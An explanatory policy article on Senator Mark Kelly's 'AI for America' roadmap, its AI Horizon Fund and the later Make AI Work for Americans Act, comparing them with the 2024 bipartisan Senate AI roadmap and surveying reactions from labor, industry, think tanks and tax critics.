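# Reception of Mark Kelly's "AI for America" roadmap and its place in Senate AI policy

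## What Kelly proposed, and the bipartisan Senate roadmap that came before it

Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, published *AI for America*, a policy paper he calls a roadmap, on September 17, 2025. Its central proposal is the AI Horizon Fund, a federal fund that AI companies would pay into, mainly to fund worker training and power and water infrastructure. A year later he wrote the fund into a bill, the Make AI Work for Americans Act. Two Democrats and two Republicans, led by Chuck Schumer of New York, then the majority leader, had released an earlier Senate roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2024 after a year of briefings and closed meetings with experts.

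Kelly's plan drew notice partly because he was already a possible candidate for president in 2028. In November 2026 he confirmed that he was weighing a run, according to Focal News' *Mark Kelly Says He's 'Thinking About' a 2028 Presidential Run* (2026). Kelly, a retired astronaut and Navy captain, had also helped negotiate the CHIPS Act of 2022, a bipartisan law to boost U.S. semiconductor manufacturing. But he was in the Senate minority when he released the roadmap. In an interview that day, he said he hoped for Republican support and promised legislation only "eventually," according to Axios' *Mark Kelly*.

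### How the AI Horizon Fund would work

Kelly argues in *AI for America* that American AI companies owe their lead to a strong middle class, good schools and public infrastructure, and that they should help maintain them. He says the payments are in the companies' own interest because they will need skilled workers, electricity and public support to keep growing. In a conversation excerpted in his Senate office's *ICYMI*, he described the fund as a partnership between AI companies, the businesses that benefit from AI, and the public.

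The fund would be a federal trust fund, an account that a law reserves for stated purposes. Its spending would be mandatory, meaning that standing law sets it and Congress does not have to approve it each year. Kelly writes that Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal program for workers who lost jobs to foreign competition, too often failed them and lacked money. A training program with guaranteed revenue would not have to seek new funding every year.

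For the revenue itself, Kelly lists three possible bases:

- large-scale use of public resources such as power, water and land;
- profits from digital advertising tools that run on AI;
- windfalls in AI-based revenue.

These charges would reach different companies. A charge on power, water and land would grow with a company's data centers, whether or not the company made a profit. A levy on advertising profits would fall on firms that sell ads, so a company that earns its money from subscriptions to its AI model might owe nothing. A windfall levy would bring in little until the windfalls arrived, which could be too late to help the first workers who lose their jobs. Kelly seems aware of this problem, because he also suggests moving money from outdated federal programs into the fund as part of the initial investment.

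Kelly does not choose among the three bases. He calls the list a starting point for conversation and asks only that the focus stay on the biggest frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. The roadmap gives no rates, no threshold for deciding which companies pay, and no estimate of what the fund would raise or spend. Kelly wants the fund's governance to keep out short-term political and business pressure, but he does not name an agency to run it. The legal nature of the payments is also vague. Kelly calls them "contributions," while the libertarian Reason Foundation, in *Democrats pivot on AI*, calls them taxes. The three bases do look like tax bases, and it is hard to see how a voluntary scheme could support mandatory spending for long.

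### Workers and data centers

The chapter on workers is the longest of the four. Kelly cites a McKinsey Global Institute estimate of 12 million job transitions by 2030, and he expects the effects to differ by career stage. New graduates may struggle to find a first job, while mid-career workers may see their roles change. Most of his six recommendations concern training. He would use the fund to expand union apprenticeships, community college courses and employers' own programs, including in trades that AI needs indirectly, such as building power lines and making chips. Training programs would share curricula and tests, so that an employer in Georgia would trust a certificate from Arizona. Congress would require the public workforce system, including local American Job Centers, to offer AI literacy training. The Bureau of Labor Statistics would collect more data on where AI creates and removes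 jobs, and report it in real time.

For people who lose their jobs, Kelly proposes an "AI economic adjustment program" with more generous unemployment insurance. This proposal goes furthest beyond training of any in the chapter, but it is among the least specific. Kelly does not set a benefit level or duration, or explain how officials would distinguish workers displaced by AI from those who lost their jobs for other reasons. Outside the numbered recommendations, he raises larger ideas, including a different work week as productivity rises and guardrails against intrusive surveillance of employees. He also argues that workers will share in the gains only if unions give them bargaining power.

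On infrastructure, Kelly is mostly concerned with who pays. Data centers use roughly 4 percent of American electricity, a share that has more than doubled since 2018, and he cites projections of up to 12 percent by 2030. One data center can use 5 million gallons of water a day. Utilities have traditionally paid for new plants and lines by raising rates for all their customers, so families and small businesses could end up paying for equipment that only a data center needs. Kelly's first principle is that the companies should pay for it. His eight recommendations include new geothermal and nuclear power, faster permits, public reporting of energy and water use, and batteries at data centers that could support the grid when demand spikes.

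How this fits with the fund is unclear. Kelly wants companies to offset their own burden on the grid and then strengthen the wider system. The roadmap does not specify whether a company's spending on its own power lines would count toward its contribution.

### Two pages on safety

The last of the four chapters, on public trust, is two pages long and the only one without numbered recommendations; the others have two, six and eight. Kelly makes one concrete suggestion, to require red-teaming of AI products before release. Red-teaming means testing a model by trying to make it fail or cause harm. "Trusted entities" would do the testing, including government agencies with money from the fund, and he mentions that the national laboratories have relevant experience. He calls this "one approach" and does not specify which models it would cover or what would happen to a model that failed.

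The second page consists largely of questions. Kelly asks how the military should use AI on the battlefield, how to protect children, how to prevent criminal use and how to keep AI from damaging elections. He also asks who should answer for real-life harm and how governments should respond to serious incidents. The questions are reasonable, but he attaches no proposals to them. His main argument for safety is also an economic one. He cites a survey in which only 41 percent of Americans were willing to trust AI, and he argues that adoption will slow without trust. The Reason Foundation saw the plan as a departure from earlier Democratic proposals, which had emphasized strong regulation of AI models, and the page counts support that view.

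### The 2024 Senate roadmap

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group wrote the earlier roadmap. Its members were two Democrats, Schumer and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. In the summer of 2023 they held three briefings for senators, including the first classified briefing for the whole Senate devoted to AI. In the fall they held nine "AI Insight Forums" with more than 150 experts. Guests at the first forum included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman, the president of the AFL-CIO (the country's main labor federation) and several civil rights leaders. Senator Elizabeth Warren and others doubted that the forums were open and inclusive enough, according to *The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024).

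The most concrete recommendation in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's 31-page roadmap was to raise federal spending on non-defense AI innovation to "at least $32 billion per year" as soon as possible. The group took the figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that had issued its final report in 2021. *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes 'Emergency' R&D Surge* (Ambrose, 2024) explains that the commission estimated agencies spent about $1 billion on such research in fiscal year 2020 and proposed doubling the sum every year for five years, which gives $32 billion. Spending had reached only about $3 billion by fiscal year 2023, and spending caps applied for the next two years. The senators therefore proposed to fill the gap with emergency appropriations, which Congress can grant outside the caps. Schumer expected to seek roughly the same amount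 for defense.

On most other subjects, the four senators passed the work to Senate committees. They asked committees to consider whether AI developers need clearer liability rules, to work out when the law should require an evaluation before a model's release, and to study whether export controls should cover powerful AI systems. But they endorsed some measures outright, including a federal data privacy law and the CREATE AI Act, a bill to authorize a national pool of research resources for AI. Miller, Lennett and Hendrix report in *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (2024) that, before the roadmap's publication, Schumer said he did not want to wait for one comprehensive plan and expected committees to turn the document into separate bills.

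### What critics said and what Congress did

Technology companies liked the senators' roadmap. Roll Call's *Senate AI 'road map' potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024) attributes this to the roadmap's light approach to regulation and its promise of federal money. Civil society groups' reactions were "almost uniformly negative," according to Miller and Hendrix (2024), who collected them in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*. Civil rights advocates objected that the senators had barely addressed discrimination by automated systems in housing, hiring and lending. Alondra Nelson, who had led the Biden White House's work on an AI Bill of Rights, criticized the closed process and said the roadmap lacked corporate accountability.

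Several critics made a narrower complaint that also bears on Kelly's paper, which was that the Senate roadmap contained too little that could become law. Public Citizen, in *Senate AI Roadmap Identifies Critical Threats. Now, Congress Must Act*, credited the senators with naming the key issues but noted that they endorsed few specific solutions. The Center for AI Policy, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, pointed out in *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024) that a year of listening had produced no draft legislation. Kak and Myers West, who direct the AI Now Institute, worried about the $32 billion because public money for AI research could strengthen the companies that already own the computing infrastructure. Five days after the release, EPIC (2024), a privacy organization, and 52 other organizations and advocates responded with a "shadow report." Axios (2024) quotes their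 warning that a process with industry "in the driver's seat" would fail the public interest.

The roadmap also drew criticism from the other side. Miller and Hendrix report that Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, praised its attention to talent and training but thought some provisions catered to "overhyped" apocalyptic risks. Schumer responded to the complaint about missing legislation by saying that the roadmap was meant to inform the committees, not to produce bills itself. Frazier reports that Schumer hoped for bipartisan bills before the end of the year.

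That did not happen. After Republicans won the Senate and the White House in November 2024, an analyst told Roll Call that the $32 billion might be a "tough sell" (*Schumer's AI road map might take GOP detour*, 2024). Schumer and House Speaker Mike Johnson had hoped to attach AI bills to must-pass legislation, but the talks had failed by the first week of December (Dowdall, *Congress makes incremental progress on AI policy*). Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for walking away. Axios (2024) reported that a few of them, including Ted Cruz of Texas, had blocked several measures, among them a bill to authorize the federal AI Safety Institute. That bill had industry support and sponsors from both parties, but Cruz saw such bills as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation.

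Congress passed only modest AI legislation. According to Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024), the annual defense bill, which Congress approved on December 18, 2024, contained the first and probably the only AI provisions of that Congress. They mostly directed the military to adopt AI and run pilot programs. Pending bills expired and had to be reintroduced in 2025. The Senate had also passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which targets intimate images created or shared without consent, and it became law in 2025. The four senators had supported work on such legislation, so their roadmap had some effect, but Congress did not adopt its spending target.

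### The two roadmaps compared

| | 2024 Senate roadmap | Kelly's roadmap, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Two Democrats and two Republicans, after nine forums | One Democrat, after talks with industry |
| Source of money | The federal budget, with emergency appropriations; at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI | Payments by AI companies into a trust fund; no amount |
| Workers | Committees to draft bills on retraining; support for better data on automation | Apprenticeships, AI literacy training, better data and more generous unemployment insurance |
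| Safety | Risk testing, export controls and a framework for deciding when to require evaluation before release | Red-teaming before release as one option; six open questions |
| Route to law | Separate bills from committees | A bill at some later date |

Under the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's 2024 plan, the government would spend more on AI research, and some of that money would probably reach the industry. Kelly would instead collect money from the industry and spend it on the people and places that AI affects. This also explains much of the difference in how the plans treat workers. The working group gave workers under two pages, part of which concerns visas for skilled immigrants, and proposed no new income support for people who lose their jobs.

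On safety, though, the 2024 roadmap is more detailed than Kelly's, which is a little surprising given how harshly critics judged it. Its language was hedged, but it gave committees a list of tasks, from setting standards for auditing AI to defending against AI-assisted biological weapons. Kelly's two pages have less substance, and they ask who should be accountable for harm, a question the four senators had referred to committees sixteen months earlier.

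Kelly never mentions the 2024 document by name, but he complains that roadmaps are everywhere and that few explain how to fund their ideas and sustain them over the long term. The Office of Sen. Mark Kelly's *Kelly Releases AI for America, a Roadmap to Make AI Work* makes "how to pay for it" the plan's selling point. His complaint is only partly fair to the 2024 document. The four senators named a sum, the committee that should provide it and a procedure for getting around the spending caps, but they gave no figure for their retraining ideas. They also identified no new revenue, so the cost would have fallen on taxpayers or added to the deficit. Emergency appropriations are a poor way to sustain a program, because Congress has to approve them each time.

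Kelly's proposal is better on that last point, at least on paper, because mandatory spending with its own source of revenue could outlast a change in the Senate majority, unlike the $32 billion target. But he gives no figure, so readers can't tell whether the fund would cover the programs he lists or only a small fraction of them.

Money was one obstacle in 2024, but the AI Safety Institute bill stalled because a few Republicans objected to its purpose, and a new source of revenue would not have changed their minds. Kelly needed Republican votes for a more contentious proposal, a charge on some of the country's most valuable companies.

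## How labor, industry, safety advocates and commentators responded to the roadmap

Nearly two dozen public figures, including a union leader, university presidents and former officials, supported Kelly's roadmap, according to The Center Square's *U.S. Sen. Mark Kelly presents ‘AI for America’ roadmap*. But most of the praise on record comes from Kelly's own office. The Center Square drew on his press release, and the longest list of favorable comments is in his office's *In the News*, a collection of press clips and X posts from the week of the release. The posts are a few sentences long at most, and none discusses how much the companies should pay. Most of the people who examined the plan at length were critics.

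### Labor

The Teamsters, a union best known for representing truck drivers and warehouse workers, thanked Kelly in a post for understanding that organized labor "needs to be at the table" when employers adopt AI. The post does not mention the AI Horizon Fund.

In addition to apprenticeships, Kelly offered unions a role, alongside other groups, in guiding how the fund spends its training money. He also wants workers to get more notice before a major disruption, and employers to consult unions about how and when to use AI and how to collect data. It is unclear how much influence this would give unions, because Kelly writes only that the government should "incentivize" employers to include them, which is weaker than a legal duty to bargain.

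The Arizona columnist Robert Robb, in *Mark Kelly's government-heavy approach to AI*, called the consultation idea the roadmap's "most disturbing feature." He argues that the largest gains from AI will come from ordinary companies using it to raise productivity, and that every obstacle to adoption delays those gains. His argument would be stronger if consultation were mandatory, but the roadmap only offers an incentive, which companies can decline.

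Julie Su, acting labor secretary under President Biden, made the fullest argument from the labor side at a launch event at Arizona State University two days after the release, which ASU News covered in *Sen. Kelly, ASU President Crow discuss AI industry workforce training*. Su said that workers had taken part in debates over earlier innovations such as the assembly line, and that those debates led to protections like the minimum wage and the 40-hour week. She also said that data centers depend on what people usually regard as public goods, so the companies should do more to meet the need they create. This second argument supports a charge on power and water better than a charge on profits.

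The presidents of Arizona State, the University of Arizona and the Arizona AFL-CIO all endorsed the plan, and their organizations could benefit from the fund. Kelly told the same event that the fund could pay for training at universities like Arizona State, at community colleges and through unions. The endorsers may well be right, but their support is weaker evidence of the plan's merit than an outside assessment would be.

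### Safety and technology-accountability groups

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors stronger AI safeguards, focused on sharing costs in its two posts about the roadmap. One said that families and workers should not bear AI's costs alone. The other called the plan "a thoughtful proposal" for a partnership with industry to build infrastructure and support workers. Neither mentioned red-teaming before release, Kelly's one concrete safety proposal. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns to rein in large technology companies, did credit Kelly with "charting a safer course" and also welcomed making those companies pay.

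The collection from Senator Mark Kelly's office does not include the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute or Encode, three groups that work on AI risks. One possible reason is that they had little to respond to, since Kelly's safety chapter consists largely of questions.

### What AI companies have said about paying

No AI company appears in the collection either, and neither do the main technology trade associations, such as TechNet, Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and NetChoice, another trade association, do not seem to have responded publicly elsewhere. Their silence does not show whether they are for or against the fund. Kelly told Axios that he had consulted industry before the release, but he did not say which companies or what they thought. Jon Shirley, a former president of Microsoft, endorsed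 the plan and said that companies and the market could not solve these problems alone, but he no longer speaks for Microsoft.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has been unusually open to AI taxes. Months before the roadmap appeared, he suggested a "token tax" on AI companies, including his own. Andrew Yang's *Tax the Bots* describes the proposal as a 3 percent tax on revenue. Amodei's version is therefore closer to a sales tax than to a strict token tax, which is a charge on each unit of text or data that a model processes or produces. If a company halved its prices and sold the same amount, it would owe half as much under a revenue tax but the same amount under a tax per token. It would owe money under either tax even if it made a loss.

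Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026, calling for a progressive tax that could be general or target AI companies' outsize profits, according to Fortune (2026). Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) quotes him warning billionaires that if they did not support a good version of such a tax, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob."

His position in June 2026 was more conditional. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a universal basic income if job losses turned out to be large and permanent. His company's plan, in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, has three levels:

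- With unemployment around 5 percent, the government would offer training grants and wage insurance, which partly compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job.
- At 10 percent, it would expand unemployment insurance and add support for the hardest-hit sectors.
- If unemployment reached unprecedented levels, it would need new sources of tax revenue to replace the incomes of a large share of workers.

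Anthropic also says it is willing to help fund the responses it recommends, and it committed $350 million to policy research and a fellowship program. This overlaps with Kelly's plan, since both would have AI companies help pay for training before a crisis. But Anthropic mentions new taxes only for the worst case, while Kelly wants a permanent source of revenue from the start. The company accepts that voluntary action cannot replace a government response that holds all companies to the same standard.

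Anthropic's position does not represent the whole industry's. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in May 2026 that the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely. His remark weakens one argument for a worker fund, but it was about jobs, not taxes. NetChoice has attacked the idea of government stakes in private AI labs, comparing it to socialist economic models. That criticism does not establish the association's view of Kelly's plan, because contributions to a fund would not give the government ownership of the labs.

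### Politicians, think tanks and scholars

Barack Obama's post was probably the most politically valuable endorsement. He wrote that "we need more ideas like the ones" Kelly had outlined, supporting the effort without committing himself to any particular charge. Arizona's Democratic governor, Katie Hobbs, and Bharat Ramamurti, a former economic adviser in the Biden White House, also praised the plan.

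The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, hosted Kelly for a conversation with its president, Neera Tanden. Its announcement, *American Leadership in AI, Science, and Innovation*, called the idea behind the fund "a commonsense principle," nearly Kelly's own phrase. Third Way, a more centrist group, was more guarded. It was glad to see Kelly "thinking seriously" about jobs and energy and wanted more Democrats to engage. In its post, Third Way discussed building skills, supporting innovators and keeping water and electricity affordable, but did not mention charging AI companies.

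Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, called the report "a good starting point." He liked its emphasis on companies' responsibility to strengthen the workforce skills, energy and infrastructure behind the American lead, and he also wanted more oversight of AI's direction. Acemoglu has argued elsewhere that the U.S. tax code favors automation over workers, a claim the Tax Foundation disputes.

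### Whether there are "enormous profits" to tap

Kelly writes that it is common sense to tap the "enormous profits" of big AI companies. The news outlet Puck objected that, apart from chipmakers like Nvidia, few Big Tech companies were profiting from AI. Robb made a similar point. He added that if AI companies did become very profitable, they would pay more corporate income tax anyway, so he saw no reason to single them out for a higher rate. He also argued that a further charge would take money they would otherwise invest in competing with China.

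Puck's objection still largely holds for the companies that specialize in building models. *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a Vanderbilt University paper (Ramzanali, 2026), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and therefore pay no federal corporate income tax.

A tax on profits could raise something or nothing from Anthropic, depending on which costs the law lets it deduct. The company reported its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). In September it expected a second straight "adjusted" profit, but its 80 percent margin left out the cost of training its models, according to *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears* (Dina, 2026). It then reported a third-quarter net loss of $23.3 billion on revenue of $17 billion, according to *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue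 but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (Associated Press, 2026). Its net loss for the first nine months of the year was $104 billion, of which $94 billion was an accounting charge related to financing agreements.

Puck's objection is strong against a profits tax on model developers but weak against Kelly's other options. The best reply to it is that Kelly's phrase, companies "developing and deploying AI," covers a much larger group than model developers. Ramzanali notes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia earn large profits from selling the infrastructure that AI runs on and from products that distribute it. It would be difficult to work out how much of the profit of a company like Meta comes from AI, but a charge on electricity or water would avoid that problem.

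The same paper partly answers Robb's point about existing taxes by citing estimates from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy that those five companies received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. The institute puts the effective federal tax rates of four of them between 1.4 percent (Amazon) and 7.9 percent (Alphabet), compared with a standard rate of 21 percent, so high profits do not guarantee high tax payments. But Ramzanali attributes part of the AI boom's tax advantage to faster write-offs for investment, which companies in other industries can also use. This supports reforming the corporate tax in general, and Robb could reasonably ask why only AI companies should pay more.

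The charge's effect on investment depends largely on its rate, which Kelly's roadmap does not set. A 3 percent charge on Anthropic's $33.2 billion in revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would have come to about $1 billion. The company has committed to spend $70 billion on computing and infrastructure over the following 12 months, so a charge of that size would hardly stop it from investing. But Robb could not know whether the actual charge would be that small.

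### Whether the grid is short of money

The Reason Foundation objected to the infrastructure half of the plan. State and local regulators oversee the rates that electric utilities charge customers, including AI companies. The foundation argues that these regulators should correct any rates that bring in too little money or divide costs unfairly.

The foundation also argues that the grid's main problem is how regulators have designed the market. Data centers could pause some work or move it to hours when demand is low, which would reduce the need for expensive power plants that run only at peak times. Lynne Kiesling, an energy economist quoted by the foundation, says current rules do too little to enable the price signals that would encourage this. Federal money would leave those rules in place, and the foundation expects it to shift the risk of failed projects from utilities and their customers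 to taxpayers.

This is a good argument against relying on the fund alone. Kelly does not explain how market rules would have to change to make grid-supporting batteries worthwhile for data center owners. The warning about taxpayers is less convincing, because AI companies would supply most of the money and losses on a bad project would fall first on the fund. Kelly's approach also has a practical advantage, since Congress can create a fund by itself, while changing how utilities divide costs among their customers would mean persuading regulators state by state.

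In his June essay, Amodei suggested a simpler remedy for household bills, writing that AI companies should cover rate increases caused by data centers and that Anthropic had already pledged to do so. That could protect customers without a federal fund, but only where companies make and keep such pledges.

The Reason Foundation concedes that Kelly's fund has a precedent in the Universal Service Fund, which requires telecommunications companies to subsidize phone and broadband service in rural and underserved areas. Ramzanali lists expanding that fund among his 34 options for taxing AI. The precedent shows that the government can make one industry pay into a dedicated fund, but it fits only part of Kelly's plan. Telecommunications companies pay to extend the kind of service they sell. AI companies would be in a fairly similar position if they paid for power lines that they also use, but paying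 to retrain an accountant who lost her job is a bigger step.

### Whether to tax for an extreme scenario

The Tax Foundation, a center-right research group, objected to the timing and design of AI taxes. In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, Alex Muresianu names Kelly's fund along with proposals by Senator Bernie Sanders and Amodei. He argues that nobody knows how disruptive AI will be and that lawmakers should not write tax policy for the most extreme outcomes. When he wrote, unemployment was 4.4 percent and he saw no evidence of massive disruption. He compares a special tax on AI to taxing railroads in the 19th century to slow them down, and warns that countries slow to adopt new technology have fallen behind.

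Muresianu prefers changes that would make sense however AI develops. Employers pay for unemployment insurance at different tax rates, which are meant to discourage firing, but he argues that this system also makes employers wary of hiring, especially people who are changing careers. He would narrow the differences between those rates, raise the cap on what businesses can deduct for worker training, and shift taxation toward consumption, for example through a value-added tax.

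Much of this argument applies better to other proposals than to Kelly's. Kelly does not want to slow AI down, and he closes the roadmap by predicting that his investments would increase adoption. He also doesn't assume that AI will make human labor obsolete. He expects workers to move between jobs, and retraining makes sense only if there are jobs to train for. Amodei's basic income is closer to the scenario Muresianu criticizes.

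But this reply weakens Kelly's case for a special tax. If AI causes roughly the kind of disruption that earlier technologies did, it is less obvious why general revenue could not fund retraining. Kelly answers that the companies that benefit most should pay, which is an argument about fairness that employment figures cannot settle.

Whether to wait before imposing the charge is also not fully settled. In June 2026 Muresianu told Roll Call that the most dire predictions "haven't really materialized." Anthropic, however, recommends tracking wages, underemployment and labor's share of national income as well as unemployment, because people may keep their jobs while pay and conditions get worse. A possible compromise would be to enact the charge now and have it rise as those measures worsen. Kelly's roadmap does not include such a trigger.

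### The lack of a path to enactment

The most immediate problem was political. Axios saw "no clear path" to enacting Kelly's proposals any time soon, in an article that his office reprinted. In *Senator Mark Kelly wants AI companies to pay into a fund*, Jon Keegan gave several reasons, including a sharply divided Congress and a White House close to top technology executives. Keegan also doubted that companies would want to pay into a government fund, and could not tell from the roadmap whether the law would require them to.

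Two days after the release, Axios' *Inside Democrats' emerging AI playbook* (2025) reported that Democrats in general had not worked out the details of how to help displaced workers. Meanwhile, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, was promoting a bill to let developers test AI with fewer federal rules.

Republican comments on AI taxes the following summer were mixed. Mike Rounds, one of four senators who wrote the 2024 Senate roadmap, told Roll Call that taxing AI would slow it down or push development to other countries. Josh Hawley of Missouri, a frequent critic of AI companies, said the push to tax them was "not bad," but he was talking about AI taxes in general and did not commit to Kelly's.

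## What became of the roadmap in the Senate

Kelly introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on September 24, 2026, a year and a week after he published the roadmap. The Act turns the AI Horizon Fund into legislation but keeps mainly the half that serves workers. Kelly took up other parts of the roadmap in smaller bills, some with Republicans, and in letters and speeches.

### From contributions to taxes

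The Act describes as taxes the company payments that the roadmap had called "contributions," and Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) drops the earlier language of partnership from its title. The Act would impose three taxes aimed at the largest technology companies, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). They would apply to digital advertising revenue, AI use as measured by the data that models generate, and AI firms' "excess profits," meaning profits above a level that the law treats as normal.

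| | The fund in the roadmap, 2025 | The fund in the Act, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Profits from AI-based advertising tools | Revenue from digital advertising |
| AI business | Windfalls in AI-based revenue | Excess profits, and a separate tax on AI use |
| Public resources | Large-scale use of power, water and land | No tax |
| Starting money | Funds moved from outdated federal programs | $30 billion from the Treasury, to be repaid |
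| Oversight | Free of short-term political pressure; no agency named | A council of AI experts, including some from labor, higher education and workforce development |
| Main uses | Workers, power and water infrastructure | Workers, small businesses and unemployment benefits |

Kelly changed the base of the advertising charge from profits to revenue, so a company that sells ads would owe it even in a year when it lost money. He changed the base of the windfall charge from revenue to profits, so it would raise little from model developers that are still making losses. Only one of the bill's three charges strictly depends on AI firms making high profits, although Roll Call writes that the bill does.

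Kelly also dropped the charge on power, water and land, which would have been the easiest to measure because utilities already meter electricity and water. He could have drawn on Ramzanali's options, which include a data center electricity tax and a water fee, as well as a token tax and a windfall profits tax.

Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, praised the Act's "admirably detailed revenue proposals" in Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). Such detail would improve on the roadmap, which had no rates or thresholds. But Roll Call reports no rates, and Kelly's office did not immediately respond when the newspaper asked how much the taxes could raise each year. Without an estimate, it is hard to judge whether the fund could pay for its programs after the first few years.

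The $30 billion advance deals with the roadmap's timing problem, because the fund could start paying before the taxes had raised much money. The Treasury would bear the risk in the meantime, though, and repaying the advance would leave the fund with less to spend on workers.

People from unions and universities would bring useful knowledge to the council overseeing the fund, but their organizations are likely to compete for its training money. The council would therefore need firm rules on conflicts of interest.

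### Benefits and jobs for displaced workers

The Act's clearest provision would require unemployment benefits to replace at least 75 percent of a worker's lost wages for 26 weeks. A worker who had earned $1,000 a week would get at least $750 a week, or $19,500 over the full 26 weeks. Arizona raised its maximum benefit to $320 a week in 2022. That is less than a third of the same worker's old pay, so the Act would more than double her benefit.

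The $30 billion advance would cover about 1.5 million payments of $19,500. If Arizona kept paying $320 and the fund only made up the difference, this worker would cost the fund $11,180, and the advance would cover about 2.7 million people like her. Many people find a job before 26 weeks are up, so the money could cover more people, but the fund also has to pay for other programs.

These sums look small beside the job losses Kelly has warned about. According to MeriTalk, he said in 2026 that by 2030 or a little later "we could wind up with 12 million unemployed people," though he added that nobody knows for sure. Full benefits for 12 million workers like the one in the example would cost $234 billion, nearly eight times the advance. But the 12 million figure also appears in his roadmap, where it is McKinsey's estimate of job transitions. Someone who changes jobs may never be unemployed, so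 the real cost would probably be much lower.

The roadmap did not explain how officials would distinguish workers displaced by AI from other people who lose their jobs. The Act may avoid the question. Al Sharpton, the civil rights leader, describes its safety net as being for people who lose work "through no fault of their own," the usual test for unemployment insurance. Covering everyone who meets that test would be easier to run, but it would also use AI companies' money for layoffs unrelated to AI, and a recession could drain the fund quickly.

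Besides benefits, the Act would support entrepreneurs and small businesses and fund "service-to-career pathways," paid positions that lead to jobs relying on human judgment, trust and physical presence. Sperling calls this a major expansion of national service and thinks it could help young people who are struggling to find entry-level work because of AI. This is a sensible addition to the roadmap, which answered displacement mostly with training, because training is of limited use to graduates who can't get a first job.

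### A tax unit of 10 kilobytes

The most specific criticism of the Act came from Andrew Leahey, who wrote the Bloomberg Tax column "Kelly's AI Tax Bill Struggles to Link Tech With Economic Harms." In a post about the column, Leahey (2026) said the bill makes "some odd choices." It puts a price on "computational processing" but defines a unit of processing as 10 kilobytes of binary data, which measures file size rather than the work a computer does.

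A unit is 10 kilobytes, or 10,000 bytes, and each character of plain English text takes up one byte. A 300-word chatbot answer is about 1,800 bytes, less than a fifth of a unit, and a 1,600-word legal memo would nearly fill one. Ten seconds of high-definition video can easily take up 10 megabytes, or 1,000 units. If every unit were taxed at the same rate, the tax on the video would be about 1,000 times the tax on the memo, even if the memo replaced several hours of a junior lawyer's work and the video was a joke made for a friend.

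Size partly reflects the amount of computing, because generating video takes far more computing than generating a page of text. But a company could halve its tax by compressing the video to half the size, without doing any less computing. A model might also work for hours on a hard problem and return one line. If only that line counted, the company would owe almost nothing for some of the most valuable work that AI does.

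Kilobytes do have one advantage over tokens, because a page has the same number of bytes whichever model processes it. Developers divide text into tokens differently, so the same page can contain more tokens on one model than on another, and a developer could reduce a token tax by making its tokens longer.

Leahey is right about the link to economic harm, at least if the rate is uniform. Kelly could reply that a tax can raise money for displaced workers without closely tracking displacement, much as other taxes pay for programs unrelated to what is taxed. That is a fair defense of the revenue, but it weakens the case for this tax over an ordinary one on corporate profits.

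### Other objections to taxing AI use

Many economists would prefer the tax on profits, because it lets companies use AI wherever it is productive and takes a share of the gains afterward. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House who has proposed his own token tax, answered this objection in an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog. He said a tax on AI would bring in more as unemployment grew, whereas corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI.

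Casar's reply assumes that AI use and unemployment rise together. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* disputes this, arguing that AI sometimes replaces workers and sometimes makes them more productive. A hospital whose doctors use AI to see more patients could owe as much tax as a company that used it to close a call center. His argument is stronger if AI mostly replaces people, which is still uncertain.

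The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, argues that a flat token tax would hurt experiments most. Companies facing rising AI bills already favor uses with a known return, such as cheaper customer support, over the harder search for new applications, and a tax would strengthen that preference. If that is right, the tax would encourage the cost-cutting uses that are most likely to eliminate jobs.

This is a bigger problem for Kelly than for Casar. In an op-ed for The American Prospect, Casar wrote that he wants the tax partly "to slow down job loss," so discouraging some AI use is one of his aims. Kelly has said his plan would increase adoption. A very low rate might do little harm to adoption, but it would raise less money.

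The newsletter also collected reactions from the technology industry. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defense company Anduril, said that a token tax would make foreign models more attractive. Congress could partly address this by taxing AI use in the United States wherever the model comes from. It would be harder to tax a company that downloads a free model and runs it on its own machines, because no provider bills the company for its use. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, asked people to "imagine a bit tax in 1995," when the commercial internet was new. The comparison fits Kelly's bill better than most token taxes, because the bill's tax is charged per kilobyte of data.

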